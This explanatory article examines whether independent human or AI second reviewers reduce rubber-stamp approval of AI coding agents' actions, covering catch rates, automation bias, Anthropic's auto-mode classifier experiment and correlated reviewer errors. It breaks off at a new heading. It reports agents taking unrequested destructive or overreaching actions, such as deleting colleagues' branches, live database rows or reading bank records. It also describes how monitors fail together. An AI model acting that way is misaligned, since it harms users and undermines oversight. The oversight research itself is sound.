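# Do independent second reviewers reduce rubber-stamp approval of AI actions?

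## What is rubber-stamp approval, and what is a second reviewer meant to change?

An AI coding agent is a language-model program that writes software and can run commands on a computer. Many of these agents ask a person for permission before running a risky command. Suppose a developer tells one to "clean up old branches". A branch is a named line of work in a code project, and copies of it usually sit both on the developer's own machine and on a server shared with colleagues. The agent lists the branches on the server, selects some by a pattern in their names, and proposes a command to delete them. The developer, who had only the local copies in mind, glances at the command and approves it, which deletes the colleagues' branches. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an agent that responded to this request with this kind of deletion, in an example adapted from the company's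 internal incident log.

The developer here is the *overseer*, the person with authority to approve or reject an AI system's output or action. *Rubber-stamp approval* is approval that the overseer gives without an examination that could have led to rejection. One proposed remedy is to add a second reviewer, either a person or another AI system, that did not produce the output and gains nothing from its approval. Few studies have directly tested this remedy on the actions of AI agents. Much of the relevant evidence comes from AI systems that only give advice, older automation such as autopilots, and work that involves no automation.

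A developer can read every character of a prompt and still be rubber-stamping if nothing on the screen could have exposed the problem. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), which looks at how agents damage users' files, gives the example of "python3 setup.py", a routine-looking command. Approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026) adds that what the overseer needs to know may lie outside the action, for instance in the steps that came before it. A second reviewer who sees only the same prompt might make up for the first one's inattention, but would still lack the information missing from the prompt.

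### Why a high approval rate proves little

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, approve 97% of its permission prompts. Anthropic suspects that many users click by reflex, but acknowledges that most of the prompts are probably for safe, routine commands.

If 99 of 100 proposed actions are safe, a perfect overseer approves 99% of them, and an overseer who never looks approves 100%. An overseer who rejects one action at random also approves 99%, but has a 1-in-100 chance of rejecting the unsafe one.

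What separates these three people is the *catch rate*, the share of bad actions that a reviewer or a review process stops. It is 100% for the perfect overseer, zero for the one who never looks, and 1% on average for the one who picks at random. Write *p* for the share of proposed actions that are bad, *c* for the catch rate, and *f* for the share of acceptable actions that the overseer rejects. Then:

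approval rate = *p*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *p*)(1 − *f*)

When *p* is 0.01, raising *c* from 0 to 1 lowers the approval rate by only one percentage point. The approval rate is the easiest number to log, but it barely reflects changes in *c*, which is the number that matters for safety.

A high catch rate alone doesn't show that an overseer is judging well, because an overseer who rejects everything has a catch rate of 100%. A fair test therefore also counts *false alarms*, which are objections to acceptable actions. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a framework that draws on psychology, computer science and law, treats monitoring AI systems as a signal detection task in which the overseer gathers cues until the evidence seems strong enough to justify stepping in. An overseer who steps in on weaker evidence will catch more bad actions but also raise more false alarms. Engineers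 often report these quantities under other names. Anthropic uses "false-negative rate" for the share of dangerous actions that get through, which is one minus the catch rate, and "false positive rate" for the share of benign actions that its check blocks.

A second reviewer who objects too readily could bring back the rubber-stamping it was meant to prevent. If one action in a hundred is bad, a reviewer who wrongly objects to 5% of the safe ones raises about five false alarms for every bad action. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical automated guards, one that sends a human five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. With the second guard, the person is tired by the three-hundredth routine approval and inclined to keep approving, so a malicious action deep in the pile goes through.

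The same caution applies to government decisions. An external audit of VioGén, a Spanish system that estimates the risk of domestic violence, found that police officers followed its recommendations in 95% of cases. The European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, writes in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) that such high agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but also asks whether the officers were judging for themselves. Answering that would require knowing how often they agreed when the recommendation was wrong. Green notes in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that official guidance sometimes treats too-frequent agreement with an algorithm as a sign that the decision is solely automated. Frequent agreement is a sensible reason to look closer, but it isn't proof, because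 a careful overseer of an accurate system would also agree often.

### Automation bias and reliance

*Automation bias* is the use of an automated system's output in place of one's own checking. The hiring paper *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes the formal definition by Mosier and colleagues, which describes the automated cue as a "heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias produces two kinds of error. In an error of *omission*, the person fails to notice a problem because the system did not flag it. In an error of *commission*, the person follows a wrong recommendation.

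Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, illustrate errors of omission with a fatal crash in 2016, in which Tesla's Autopilot failed to distinguish a white trailer from a bright sky while the driver was watching a film. Their example of errors of commission is the US Army's Patriot missile system, whose operators followed incorrect directions from the automation. They also describe a case of automation bias that didn't involve AI. A faulty accounting system at the UK Post Office led to the wrongful prosecution of 736 sub-postmasters because people kept believing it despite substantial evidence against it.

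With a coding agent, an error of omission might be a developer inspecting only the commands that the software marks as risky, and so missing an unmarked upload of private code to a public site. An error of commission might be a developer deleting branches because the agent said they were stale. The EDPS paper borrows the term "quasi-automation" for arrangements like these, in which a person signs off but the machine in effect makes the decision.

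Overseers also rubber-stamp a machine's decisions without believing they are correct. Robodebt was an Australian scheme that matched tax and welfare records between 2016 and 2019 and sent people notices of debt. According to the EDPS, many employees processed the notices without proper review because performance targets rewarded volume, although in theory they had the power and understanding to override the system. Telling such an employee that a notice looks doubtful may achieve little. Fatigue is another cause. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), on how software practitioners make permission decisions, warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue rather than preference, so a tool that learns from a user's approvals could infer a preference the user doesn't have.

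Automation bias concerns how a person reaches a decision, while over-reliance and under-reliance describe how the decision turns out. *Over-reliance* is accepting a wrong AI output, and *under-reliance* is rejecting a correct one. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces this vocabulary to research on older automation by Parasuraman and Riley, who distinguished the "misuse" of automation from its "disuse" in 1997.

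| | Overseer approves | Overseer rejects |
|---|---|---|
| **Action is acceptable** | Correct approval | False alarm (under-reliance) |
| **Action is bad** | Miss (over-reliance) | Catch |

Most rubber-stamped approvals are correct approvals (the top-left cell), which is why the habit is comfortable. A developer who clicks through 99 harmless prompts is right 99 times but gets no practice at spotting a harmful one. A second reviewer ought to turn misses into catches. If it also turns correct approvals into false alarms, somebody has to decide whether the extra catches justify them.

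### Advice or consent

The term *second reviewer* covers two different jobs. An *adviser* gives the overseer an opinion but does not decide. A *second approver* is another person or system that must also consent before the action goes ahead. In the branch example, an adviser might point out that four of the branches contain work from this week and leave the developer to choose. With a second approver, the delete command would not run until a colleague had also agreed to it.

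*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) discusses "guardian agents" that could watch how a person and an agent work together and alert or assist the person when oversight seems to be weakening. Such a guardian is only an adviser, so any benefit depends on the overseer, who may be tired, hurried or unconvinced and can ignore it. Advice can also fail because the advisers have no power. When the English exams regulator Ofqual standardised grades by algorithm in 2020, it set up an External Advisory Group, but the EDPS points out that the group could not change how the algorithm was applied.

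A second approver can veto an action without persuading anyone. But either reviewer can now block a good action, so false alarms tend to add up. Another danger is *social loafing*, reduced effort on a task because someone else shares responsibility for it. Each approver can assume that the other is reading carefully. When Gaube and colleagues tried out their framework on a hiring process, they wrote down the roles and decision thresholds and identified a risk that responsibility would diffuse across the two designated overseers. This was an exercise on paper, so it did not test whether overseers actually put in less effort.

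The EDPS lists four conditions for effective oversight, taken from Sterz and colleagues: a means to intervene, access to the relevant information, the agency to override the system, and intentions that fit the role. A second reviewer could supply information that the overseer lacks, and one who answers to someone else could also bring better intentions. But adding a reviewer does little for agency. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment services used an algorithm to sort job seekers into categories. Client advisors could formally override it, but some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides. A second advisor under one of those managers would have faced the same limits.

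### What "independent" can mean

Organisations that use two reviewers often call this the four-eyes principle. The EDPS recommends it to detect occasional mistakes, reduce individual biases and strengthen accountability. It distinguishes two versions. In the sequential version, one operator decides and a second then confirms or challenges the decision. In the parallel version, both assess the case at the same time without knowing each other's conclusions.

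In the parallel version, the second reviewer is independent in the sense of *judging without seeing the first verdict*, which prevents them from simply copying it. People also call a reviewer independent for *having no stake in approval*. A reviewer with such a stake may have a *conflict of interest*, meaning a stake in the decision that differs from the interest of the person they advise or protect. The Robodebt staff, with their volume targets, are an example. Reviewers can also be statistically independent, by *making different errors*. Two reviewers have *correlated errors* when they err on the same cases more often than they would by chance. If the second reviewer misses every bad action that the first one misses, the second review catches nothing new, even if it is honest and uninfluenced.

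A reviewer can easily have one of these properties without the others. An outside consultant on a flat fee has no stake in whether the branches disappear. But if the request shows the developer's "looks fine" at the top, the consultant judges it knowing the first answer. If both people also learnt from the same checklist, they will tend to overlook the same things. A teammate from another speciality who reviews the command without seeing the developer's answer may well make different errors, but has a strong reason to approve if their bonus depends on shipping by Friday.

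In August 2026, for example, Anthropic made "auto mode" the default for new Claude Code sessions on its Pro, Max and Team plans. In this mode, a classifier model decides whether to allow or block each action, replacing most permission prompts. Anthropic's engineers remove the agent's own messages from what the classifier sees, so that a persuasive rationale from the agent cannot sway it. The classifier therefore has much of the first property, since it judges the action without the agent's case for it. It does not clearly have the second, because the same company sells the agent and builds the check, and a check that blocks too much makes the product worse. The agent and the classifier are also both models from one developer, so they could plausibly share blind spots rather than make different errors, and only measurement can show how many they share.

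### What depends on it in law and practice

The EU's AI Act requires a second reviewer for some AI outputs. Its Article 14, given in consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires that people can effectively oversee high-risk AI systems, and it mentions automation bias. For remote biometric identification, such as matching a face in a crowd to a database, nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum are exempt from this two-person rule where EU or national law considers it disproportionate. The Article 14 duties will apply from December 2027 for the class of systems that includes biometric identification, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 14*, and from August 2028 for AI systems that fall under the Act's Annex I.

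The Act requires fairly little independence between the two reviewers. The accompanying recital, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows them to come from the same organisation and to include the person who operates the system. Both may therefore have a stake in the answer, and the article does not require their errors to differ. The word "separately" suggests that neither should rely on the other's verdict, though the article does not say so explicitly.

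Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, describes the human reviewer as quickly becoming the default safeguard in US policy for government AI. But *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports that Perplexity and Anthropic, which sell agents, told a US government consultation that approval fatigue is a core vulnerability, because people get used to the prompts and stop scrutinising them. Regulators have not settled how they will test for this. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes options ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical evaluations of whether the oversight works. A checklist can confirm that two people signed, but measuring what they would have caught requires a test with known bad cases.

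Green gives the strongest reason to insist on the more demanding kind of review. He surveyed 41 policies on human oversight of government algorithms and found that they rest on an unexamined assumption that people can do the overseeing. Regulators do warn against review that is a "token gesture". Green argues that oversight policies not only waste effort but also legitimise flawed systems, because an agency can justify deploying a poor algorithm on the ground that a human checks it, then blame the human when it fails.

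Green's argument implies that a second reviewer who catches nothing would add to the false reassurance, because two signatures look safer than one, and would supply one more person to blame. The argument assumes that people oversee badly, so it is weaker wherever someone can show that a second reviewer raises the catch rate without causing too many false alarms. It also applies better to public agencies than to a developer's laptop. A welfare claimant has no part in reviewing the debt notice, whereas a developer who approves a bad command often loses their own work. But the colleagues whose branches disappeared had no part in that review either.

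## How often do overseers let bad AI actions through, and why?

Anthropic's August 2026 announcement about auto mode included an experiment on how many dangerous commands people catch. A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to do coding work with Claude Code in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command. The vendor recorded whether the tester approved the command, which did not run in either case.

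The testers blocked 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. The auto mode classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, while testers blocked only 6 that it allowed. Subtraction gives the other two cells below, 137 commands that both blocked and 110 that both allowed.

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed |
|---|---|---|
| **Tester blocked** | 137 | 6 |
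| **Tester approved** | 800 | 110 |

Testers caught about 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it let through (6 of 116). The commands it let through seem to have been harder for people to catch too, so a person and a model may be less likely than hoped to catch what the other misses.

The testers' catch rate also fell as sessions went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. In ordinary use, people reject 3% of Claude Code's permission prompts. The two groups differ, but testers late in a session were apparently only a little more likely to reject a dangerous command than ordinary users are to reject a command of any kind.

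The 13.6% catch rate may not apply to developers in general. Anthropic was testing its own product and used the result to justify changing it. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they would have lost nothing if a file had been deleted. Developers working on their own code might read more carefully, although they also know that nobody is scoring them. Anthropic doesn't report a false-alarm rate for the testers, so some of the 143 catches may have come from people who rejected prompts more or less at random.

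Each tester also saw just one planted command. The average across 1,053 testers is precise to within about two percentage points, but it can't show whether a few careful people would catch most dangerous commands or everyone would catch one now and then. The fall from 17% to 5% compares different testers, so it doesn't show that individual testers grew careless. Those who had clicked through 50 prompts before the planted one may have been fast clickers from the start.

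### What people do in ordinary use

The announcement that reported a 97% approval rate for permission prompts also reported that users reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents for approval. So the same users do push back on the agent, but rarely at the prompts meant to stop dangerous commands. An earlier Anthropic post put the approval rate for prompts at 93%.

Those rates cover only the prompts that people still see. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without asking for approval. Most of these rules were broad. About 5% of users allowed any shell command, and another 43% allowed any program in a language such as Python, which Anthropic considers nearly equivalent. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission checks switched off.

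Reports of actual damage show the same behaviour. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* finds that inadequate user review contributed to 105 of 290 reported cases of agents harming users' files. In 80, the user had set actions to be approved automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not give enough information to judge by (some cases involve both). An adviser who comments on prompts could not have helped when no prompt appeared, but a second approver could have, provided the user couldn't switch off that approval too.

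Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model graded the harm in each. Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained a harmful action of production-level severity that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database. In auto mode, 2.4% did. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Both percentages apply only to flagged sessions, not to sessions in general.

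### Experiments from outside the developer

Two other studies of people approving agents' actions found higher, though still poor, catch rates. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, recruited 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an assistant through a simulated day. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading the user's bank transactions to help with a travel budget. The 34 people who had to approve or reject each action let through 96 of 238 overreaching ones (40%) and approved 94% of the necessary ones.

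Some of that 40% is debatable. Thirty of the 34 let the assistant phone the airport to confirm a flight, which many users would welcome even if they hadn't asked for it. Without that action, the approval rate drops to 32%. But 12 let the assistant permanently delete an old timesheet, and 7 let it announce publicly that the user was travelling.

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* describes an experiment in which 80 volunteers each judged 12 proposed actions, half of them malicious. One group saw a conventional prompt and approved 66 of 120 malicious actions (55%). A second group also saw the user's original restrictions and a full log of earlier steps, and approved 32.5%. A third group saw the same facts combined into one statement of what the action would do, and approved 24%. The gap between 32.5% and 24% could be chance, but the drop from 55% is large. Lack of information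 therefore accounted for much of what looks like carelessness in the first group. The fuller displays roughly doubled the time per decision, from 16 seconds to between 33 and 39, and people who saw them approved slightly fewer legitimate actions.

| Study | Overseers | Bad actions shown to each | Catch rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | 1 in a whole session | 14% | Not given |
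| *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, conventional prompt | 20 volunteers | 6 of 12 | 45% | 8% |
| Yan, approval of every action | 34 non-developers | 7 of 18 | 60% | 6% |

The catch rate was lowest where bad actions were rarest, even though Anthropic's planted commands were "clearly dangerous" and Yan's overreaching actions were often mild. The studies also differed in their participants, tasks and session length, so this comparison can't establish that rarity lowered the catch rate.

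People also miss errors when they review an agent's finished work. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, had 36 people complete programming tasks with a coding agent. Sometimes the agent's code was correct, sometimes it failed the automated checks, and sometimes it contained a defect that the checks missed. Participants readily spotted the failed checks but often missed the hidden defects while feeling highly confident. Some ran generic checks that could not have exposed the defect, and others produced evidence of it but misread it. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, similarly found developers treating passed tests as a guarantee that the code was correct. A second reviewer who reruns the same tests will get the same results.

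### Automation bias

The classic measurements of automation bias come from simulated flying rather than AI agents. *Automation*, Skitka's report to NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students used a joystick to keep a target centred while watching gauges and a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them which button to press. They knew that the aid sometimes made mistakes and that the gauges never did.

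The aid failed to announce six of the 100 events. Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of those six (41%), while students without it, who had to watch the gauges for every event, missed 0.18 (3%). These misses were errors of omission. The aid also gave six instructions that the gauges or map contradicted, and students followed an average of 3.92 of them (65%). Only one student never made this error of commission, and nearly a quarter made it every time.

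The students did this even though they didn't think the aid was infallible. On average they guessed that it announced events correctly about 81% of the time, when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that the aid relieved them of responsibility made more of both kinds of error. Relying on the aid was reasonable overall, since students who had it responded correctly to about 89 of the 100 events, compared with 84 for those without it.

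Approving an agent's command resembles the commission half of this experiment, but the command is harder to check. Skitka's students had an infallible gauge on the same screen as the bad instruction, while a developer who doubts a delete command has to look up which branches it would delete.

Coming to the decision fresh doesn't protect a second reviewer, because the recommendation itself sways them. Having no stake in the outcome doesn't protect them either. Skitka's students gained nothing by obeying the aid but did so anyway. In her follow-up experiment, adding a co-pilot to watch the same display made no significant difference. A second reviewer would have a better chance of catching a bad action if they first worked out what should happen from the user's request and the state of the system, and only then read the agent's proposal.

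### Habituation and fatigue

*Habituation* is a weakening response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. *Fatigue* is a loss of capacity from sustained effort. The two should need different remedies. A night's sleep should cure fatigue, but a habituated person may still click through the same familiar box the next day. A prompt that looks different might regain a habituated person's attention without making a tired person any sharper.

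The fall from 17% to 5% in Anthropic's experiment fits both explanations, because testers who had seen more prompts had also worked longer. It also fits a third explanation, that someone who has seen 50 harmless prompts in a row has good grounds to expect the next one to be harmless. To tell these explanations apart, an experimenter could give some testers a break and others a redesigned prompt, or spread the same number of prompts over different lengths of time. Anthropic reports no such comparison.

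The rejection rate for plans weakly suggests habituation rather than general tiredness, which ought to make people careless about plans as well as prompts. However, a user may reject a plan because they want a different design, and a plan in plain English is easier to judge than a line of shell code.

Interviews suggest that tiredness is only part of the reason overseers let bad actions through. Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed twelve regular AI users before their experiment. One described examining the system's work at first but becoming "mindless" after finding it good. Another recalled that a made-up citation "snapped me out of it". *Let the Agent Do It?* also reports that software practitioners monitored an agent more or less closely depending on how risky the task felt and how much they trusted the agent, as well as on time and fatigue. These are people's own accounts of their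 attention, and one of Dissanayake's interviewees said that when busy they might not even notice.

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that overseeing agents erodes the skills oversight requires, over months rather than hours. It is a position paper that draws on earlier research into automation and AI use, not a new experiment. People who hand over work get less practice at it, so they become worse at recognising when it has gone wrong. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. Developers often use people's approval as a signal when training or evaluating AI systems. If tired overseers approve anything that reads smoothly, training could reward confident summaries and simplified plans that are easy to skim, which would make later approvals even less careful.

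Its proposed remedies include enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and shifts that split long-running work among several people. It also suggests planting known errors in an agent's output and sending overseers who miss them for a rest or retraining. This is much the same method Anthropic's experiment used, but applied as a routine check.

A fresh second reviewer should be able to remove the effects of tiredness and habituation. Anthropic's figures allow a rough estimate of the benefit. If those two causes explained the whole decline, replacing a late-session overseer with a fresh one would raise the catch rate from 5% to 17%, but the fresh overseer would still approve about five in six dangerous commands. A second reviewer who must approve every prompt will tire as the developer does, reaching the fiftieth prompt at the same time, so the arrangement needs either frequent rotation or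 far fewer prompts for the second reviewer. Rest also won't restore lost skill if the second reviewer has spent the past year approving agents' work too.

### The rarity of bad actions

People can miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, even if they are neither tired nor habituated. Wolfe and colleagues showed this in 2005 with visual search, which involves no AI. Baggage screening is the usual example of a search for rare targets.

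Signal detection theory offers one explanation. Suppose an overseer notices something odd about a command, and write *L* for how many times likelier that oddity is in a bad action than in an acceptable one. With *p* again standing for the share of actions that are bad, an overseer who wants to keep the total cost of mistakes as low as possible should reject when

*L* > ((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

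If half of all actions are bad and a miss is as harmful as a false alarm, an overseer is justified in rejecting any action with *L* above 1. If only one action in a hundred is bad, *L* has to exceed 99. An overseer with the higher threshold will miss more bad actions, even if they can tell bad actions from good ones equally well. Misses are usually far more harmful than false alarms, which lowers the threshold. If a miss is 99 times as harmful, the threshold is 1 again. But a developer deals with false alarms every day and may never have experienced the harm from a miss.

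This is why experiments with a high proportion of bad actions may overstate how well overseers catch them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* acknowledges this limitation of its even split between benign and malicious requests, and calls for studies that vary the proportion.

One comparison in Yan's study comes close to testing whether people miss more bad actions when those actions are rare, and the result doesn't fit that theory well. For 44 participants, a model approved eight of the 18 actions by itself and passed on the other ten, including all seven that overreached. So 70% of the actions these participants reviewed were bad, compared with 39% for those who reviewed all 18. Under the theory, they should have objected more readily, but they approved 46% of the overreaching actions, slightly more than the 40% in the other group. Perhaps they assumed that the model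 had already weeded out anything serious, or perhaps ten prompts were too few to reveal the pattern. Yan did not design the study to test the effect of rarity.

Bad actions are as rare for a second reviewer as for the first, and sometimes rarer. If 1% of actions are bad and a classifier stops 89% of those, only about one in 900 of the actions it passes on to a human reviewer is bad. A person who reviews only the actions the classifier has flagged sees a much higher share of bad ones, though Yan's result suggests that this alone may not make people more sceptical.

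### The cost of saying no

Rejecting an action creates work even when the rejection is right, because the agent stops and someone has to work out what should happen instead. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this extra work matters in a randomised experiment with 2,784 online workers. Each worker saw ten tables from company reports and judged whether the greenhouse-gas figure suggested for each was right. The researchers presented the suggestions as an AI's but had written them by hand to control the errors. The experiment is evidence about how people review AI advice, not agents' actions.

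Half the workers only had to mark wrong figures as wrong, while the other half also had to supply the right ones. Those with the extra task marked fewer figures as wrong and accepted more errors, but they also wrongly "corrected" fewer good figures. Their overall accuracy was 68%, against 66% for the other group, and there was no difference once the researchers adjusted for differences between the workers. The extra task therefore raised their threshold for objecting, as rare errors also do, without making them worse at telling right figures from wrong ones. This shift matters when an agent can delete a database, because approving a bad action can then do much more harm than rejecting a good one.

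A second reviewer seems better placed to remove this cause than the others in this section, because the person who objects need not be the person who makes the repair. Beck and colleagues recommend that kind of split for annotation work, with one group judging the suggestions and another fixing the ones the first group rejects, but they did not test it. It would work less well if the second reviewer had to argue every objection out with an impatient developer, since arguing also takes effort.

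Some errors were too hard for most of the workers to catch. They caught 82% of the wrong figures that looked like typing mistakes, but only 31% of those they couldn't recognise without understanding the reporting rules. Another worker with the same background would probably have missed the same errors.

Half the workers could win a £0.75 bonus for being among the most accurate 10%, but they did no better than the rest. A larger bonus might still work, since this one was small and hard to win. Attitudes to AI and automation, which 1,230 of the workers had reported a week before the task, mattered more. Workers with a favourable view accepted more of the wrong figures, while sceptics were more accurate overall, despite rejecting more of the correct ones. The researchers could not assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics may explain their accuracy. Still, an organisation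 choosing a second reviewer would have more reason to look for a sceptic than to offer a small bonus, if it can accept more false alarms.

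## How much could a second reviewer catch in principle?

With a second approver, a bad action gets through only if both reviewers miss it. Write *m*₁ and *m*₂ for their miss rates (a miss rate is one minus the catch rate) and ρ for the correlation between their misses. ρ is 0 if a miss by one makes a miss by the other no more likely, and 1 if they always miss the same actions. Then:

share missed by both = *m*₁*m*₂ + ρ√(*m*₁(1 − *m*₁)*m*₂(1 − *m*₂))

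The first term is what two reviewers with unrelated errors would both miss, and the second is what correlated errors add. The formula holds for people and machines. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) applies it to an AI agent and the AI system that audits it.

The table shows what two equally good reviewers would catch together. The 13.6% is the catch rate of the testers in Anthropic's experiment on coding agents. The other catch rates and all the values of ρ are illustrative.

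| Each reviewer alone | Both, ρ = 0 | Both, ρ = 0.5 | Both, ρ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 13.6% | 25.4% | 19.5% | 13.6% |
| 50% | 75% | 62.5% | 50% |
| 90% | 99% | 94.5% | 90% |

If both reviewers have the same catch rate *c*, the second catches a share (1 − ρ)*c* of what the first missed. At ρ = 0.5, a second tester from Anthropic's pool would catch only 6.8% of the dangerous commands the first had approved.

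Even if nobody has measured ρ, the individual catch rates limit how much the pair can catch. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* (2026), on the reliability of systems built from several AI agents, proves the lower and upper limits when only the individual success rates are known. If each reviewer catches 13.6% of bad actions, the pair catches between 13.6% and 27.2%. The pair reaches the upper limit only if the two never catch the same action, and even then it misses nearly three-quarters of the bad actions.

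### Why reviewers miss the same actions

Reviewers' errors can be correlated simply because some bad actions are harder to spot than others. Workers in Beck and colleagues' study, for example, caught 82% of the errors that looked like typing mistakes but only 31% of those that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Suppose the two kinds are equally common and two such workers judge separately. Each would catch 56.5% of all errors. If their misses were independent, together they would catch 81%, but they would actually catch about 75% because both tend to miss the hard errors. This corresponds to a ρ of about 0.26, and hiding the first verdict from the second reviewer does not lower it.

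Ghanem and Al-Bander recount a decades-old software engineering experiment in which Knight and Leveson had 27 versions of a program written independently to the same specification. The versions failed together far more often than they would have if their errors had been unrelated.

How correlated two people's errors are also depends on why the first person erred. In *Guidance on Dependence Assessment in SPAR-H*, a paper on estimating human error in nuclear plants, Whaley and Kelly (2012) distinguish slips from mistakes. After a slip, the operator still understands the situation, so a second error is no more likely than usual. After a mistake, the operator misunderstands the situation, so later actions based on that misunderstanding will probably be wrong too. Whaley and Kelly warn that even a different crew may share the misunderstanding, because it can come from the organisation's culture.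 New information breaks the link if it is good enough to change someone's mind. In the branch example, a second developer would probably catch a command that the first had misread. But if the whole team believes that branches with a certain name are always disposable, the second developer needs to see who last worked on them to catch the error.

The standard handbook for nuclear safety analysts, from 1983, uses an equation of the same form as the simplified one above, with 5%, 14.3% and 50% for low, moderate and high dependence between two human actions. According to Yang and Park (2026), in *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data*, those values never had a documented basis, though analysts have used them unchanged for over four decades. Yang and Park's own estimates, from students operating a simulated plant, range from 20% to 100% across eight pairs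 of tasks. Each estimate rests on only one or two trials in which both tasks failed, and the same student did both tasks. A ρ of 0.5 for two people approving an agent's commands is therefore conceivable, but none of this evidence establishes it.

There are better measurements for pairs of AI systems, and they vary widely. In *Harnessing Disagreement* (2026), two AI agents triaged 82,332 cases and were wrong on 19.3% and 19.7% of them. If their errors had been unrelated, both would have been wrong on 3.8% of cases. Both were wrong on 13.4%, which gives a ρ of 0.61. In *Exposure is not manifestation* (2026), two automated checkers of AI replies had a ρ of only about 0.10, but that figure is provisional because the paper treats another model's labels as the truth.

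Choosing a more accurate second model may not help as much as its accuracy suggests. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that more accurate models agree with each other more often when they are both wrong. In an invented example, two reviewers that each catch 80% of bad actions, with a correlation of ρ = 0.2 between their misses, catch 92.8% together, while two that each catch 85% with ρ = 0.6 catch 90.1%.

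A single ρ also averages over normal conditions and conditions in which reviewers fail together. *The Illusion of Independent Quorums* (2026) simulated a panel of three reviewers in which two votes decide. The panel failed on 0.4% of unsafe tasks in normal conditions, but on 99.6% when the reviewers shared a faulty observation. For example, if an agent's log wrongly lists a live database as a test copy, reviewers who rely on the log are likely to approve deleting the database.

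### Adding more reviewers

An organisation might hope to overcome correlation by adding reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander use a formula from survey sampling to work out how many unrelated opinions a panel of *n* reviewers is worth:

effective number of reviewers = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

If the correlation between reviewers' errors (ρ) is 0.5, a panel of any size is worth no more than two independent reviewers. In one cited measurement, nine AI judges from seven model families were worth about two independent judges, which implies a ρ of about 0.44. However, those judges were scoring text, not approving actions.

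Ghanem and Al-Bander also model the case where reviewers that share a component, such as the underlying model, all miss some of the same faults. If each reviewer misses 10% of faults, and 4.6% of faults are missed by all of them, adding more such reviewers cannot bring the miss rate below 4.6%. A second reviewer whose errors were unrelated to the first's would bring it down to 1%. The 4.6% is the highest value consistent with the nine-judge result, so the true value could be much lower.

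The same model also covers a reviewer with both correlated errors and a stake in approval. In one example, an AI auditor would catch 90% of faults on its own, but nine-tenths of its misses come from components it shares with the system under audit. It then catches only about 10% of the faults that system missed. If the internal team running the audit reports what it finds with a probability of 0.6, only 5.9% of the missed faults are reported. Ghanem and Al-Bander chose both inputs themselves, so the 5.9% illustrates how the two weaknesses multiply and is not a measured rate.

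### If sharing the task reduces effort

So far each reviewer has worked as hard in a pair as alone. With social loafing, the catch rates themselves fall. Two reviewers with unrelated errors do no better than one working alone when each one's catch rate drops to:

1 − √(1 − *c*)

If a lone reviewer catches 50%, two independent reviewers break even with that when each catches 29.3%, a cut of about 41%. If a lone reviewer catches 90%, the break-even rate is 68.4%, a cut of about 24%. Better reviewers can slacken less before the benefit disappears because a second one adds less. When their errors are correlated, reviewers can slacken even less, so at ρ = 0.5, two reviewers who would each catch 50% alone break even after a cut of only 24%.

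These are thresholds, not estimates of how much less effort people put in. The pair can do worse than one person only if both reviewers put in less effort. If the first stops reading but the second works as hard as ever, the pair still catches whatever the second would have caught alone.

People may also take more risks because they feel better protected. If a second reviewer halves the share of bad actions that get through, but the developer then gives the agent enough freedom to attempt twice as many bad actions, the same number get through as before. Scott Sagan called this problem overcompensation in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, which gives three reasons why extra guards might make nuclear sites less secure. The other two are common-mode error and social shirking, which correspond to correlated errors and social loafing. In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated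 adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. Neither work involves AI.

### An adviser has to be heeded

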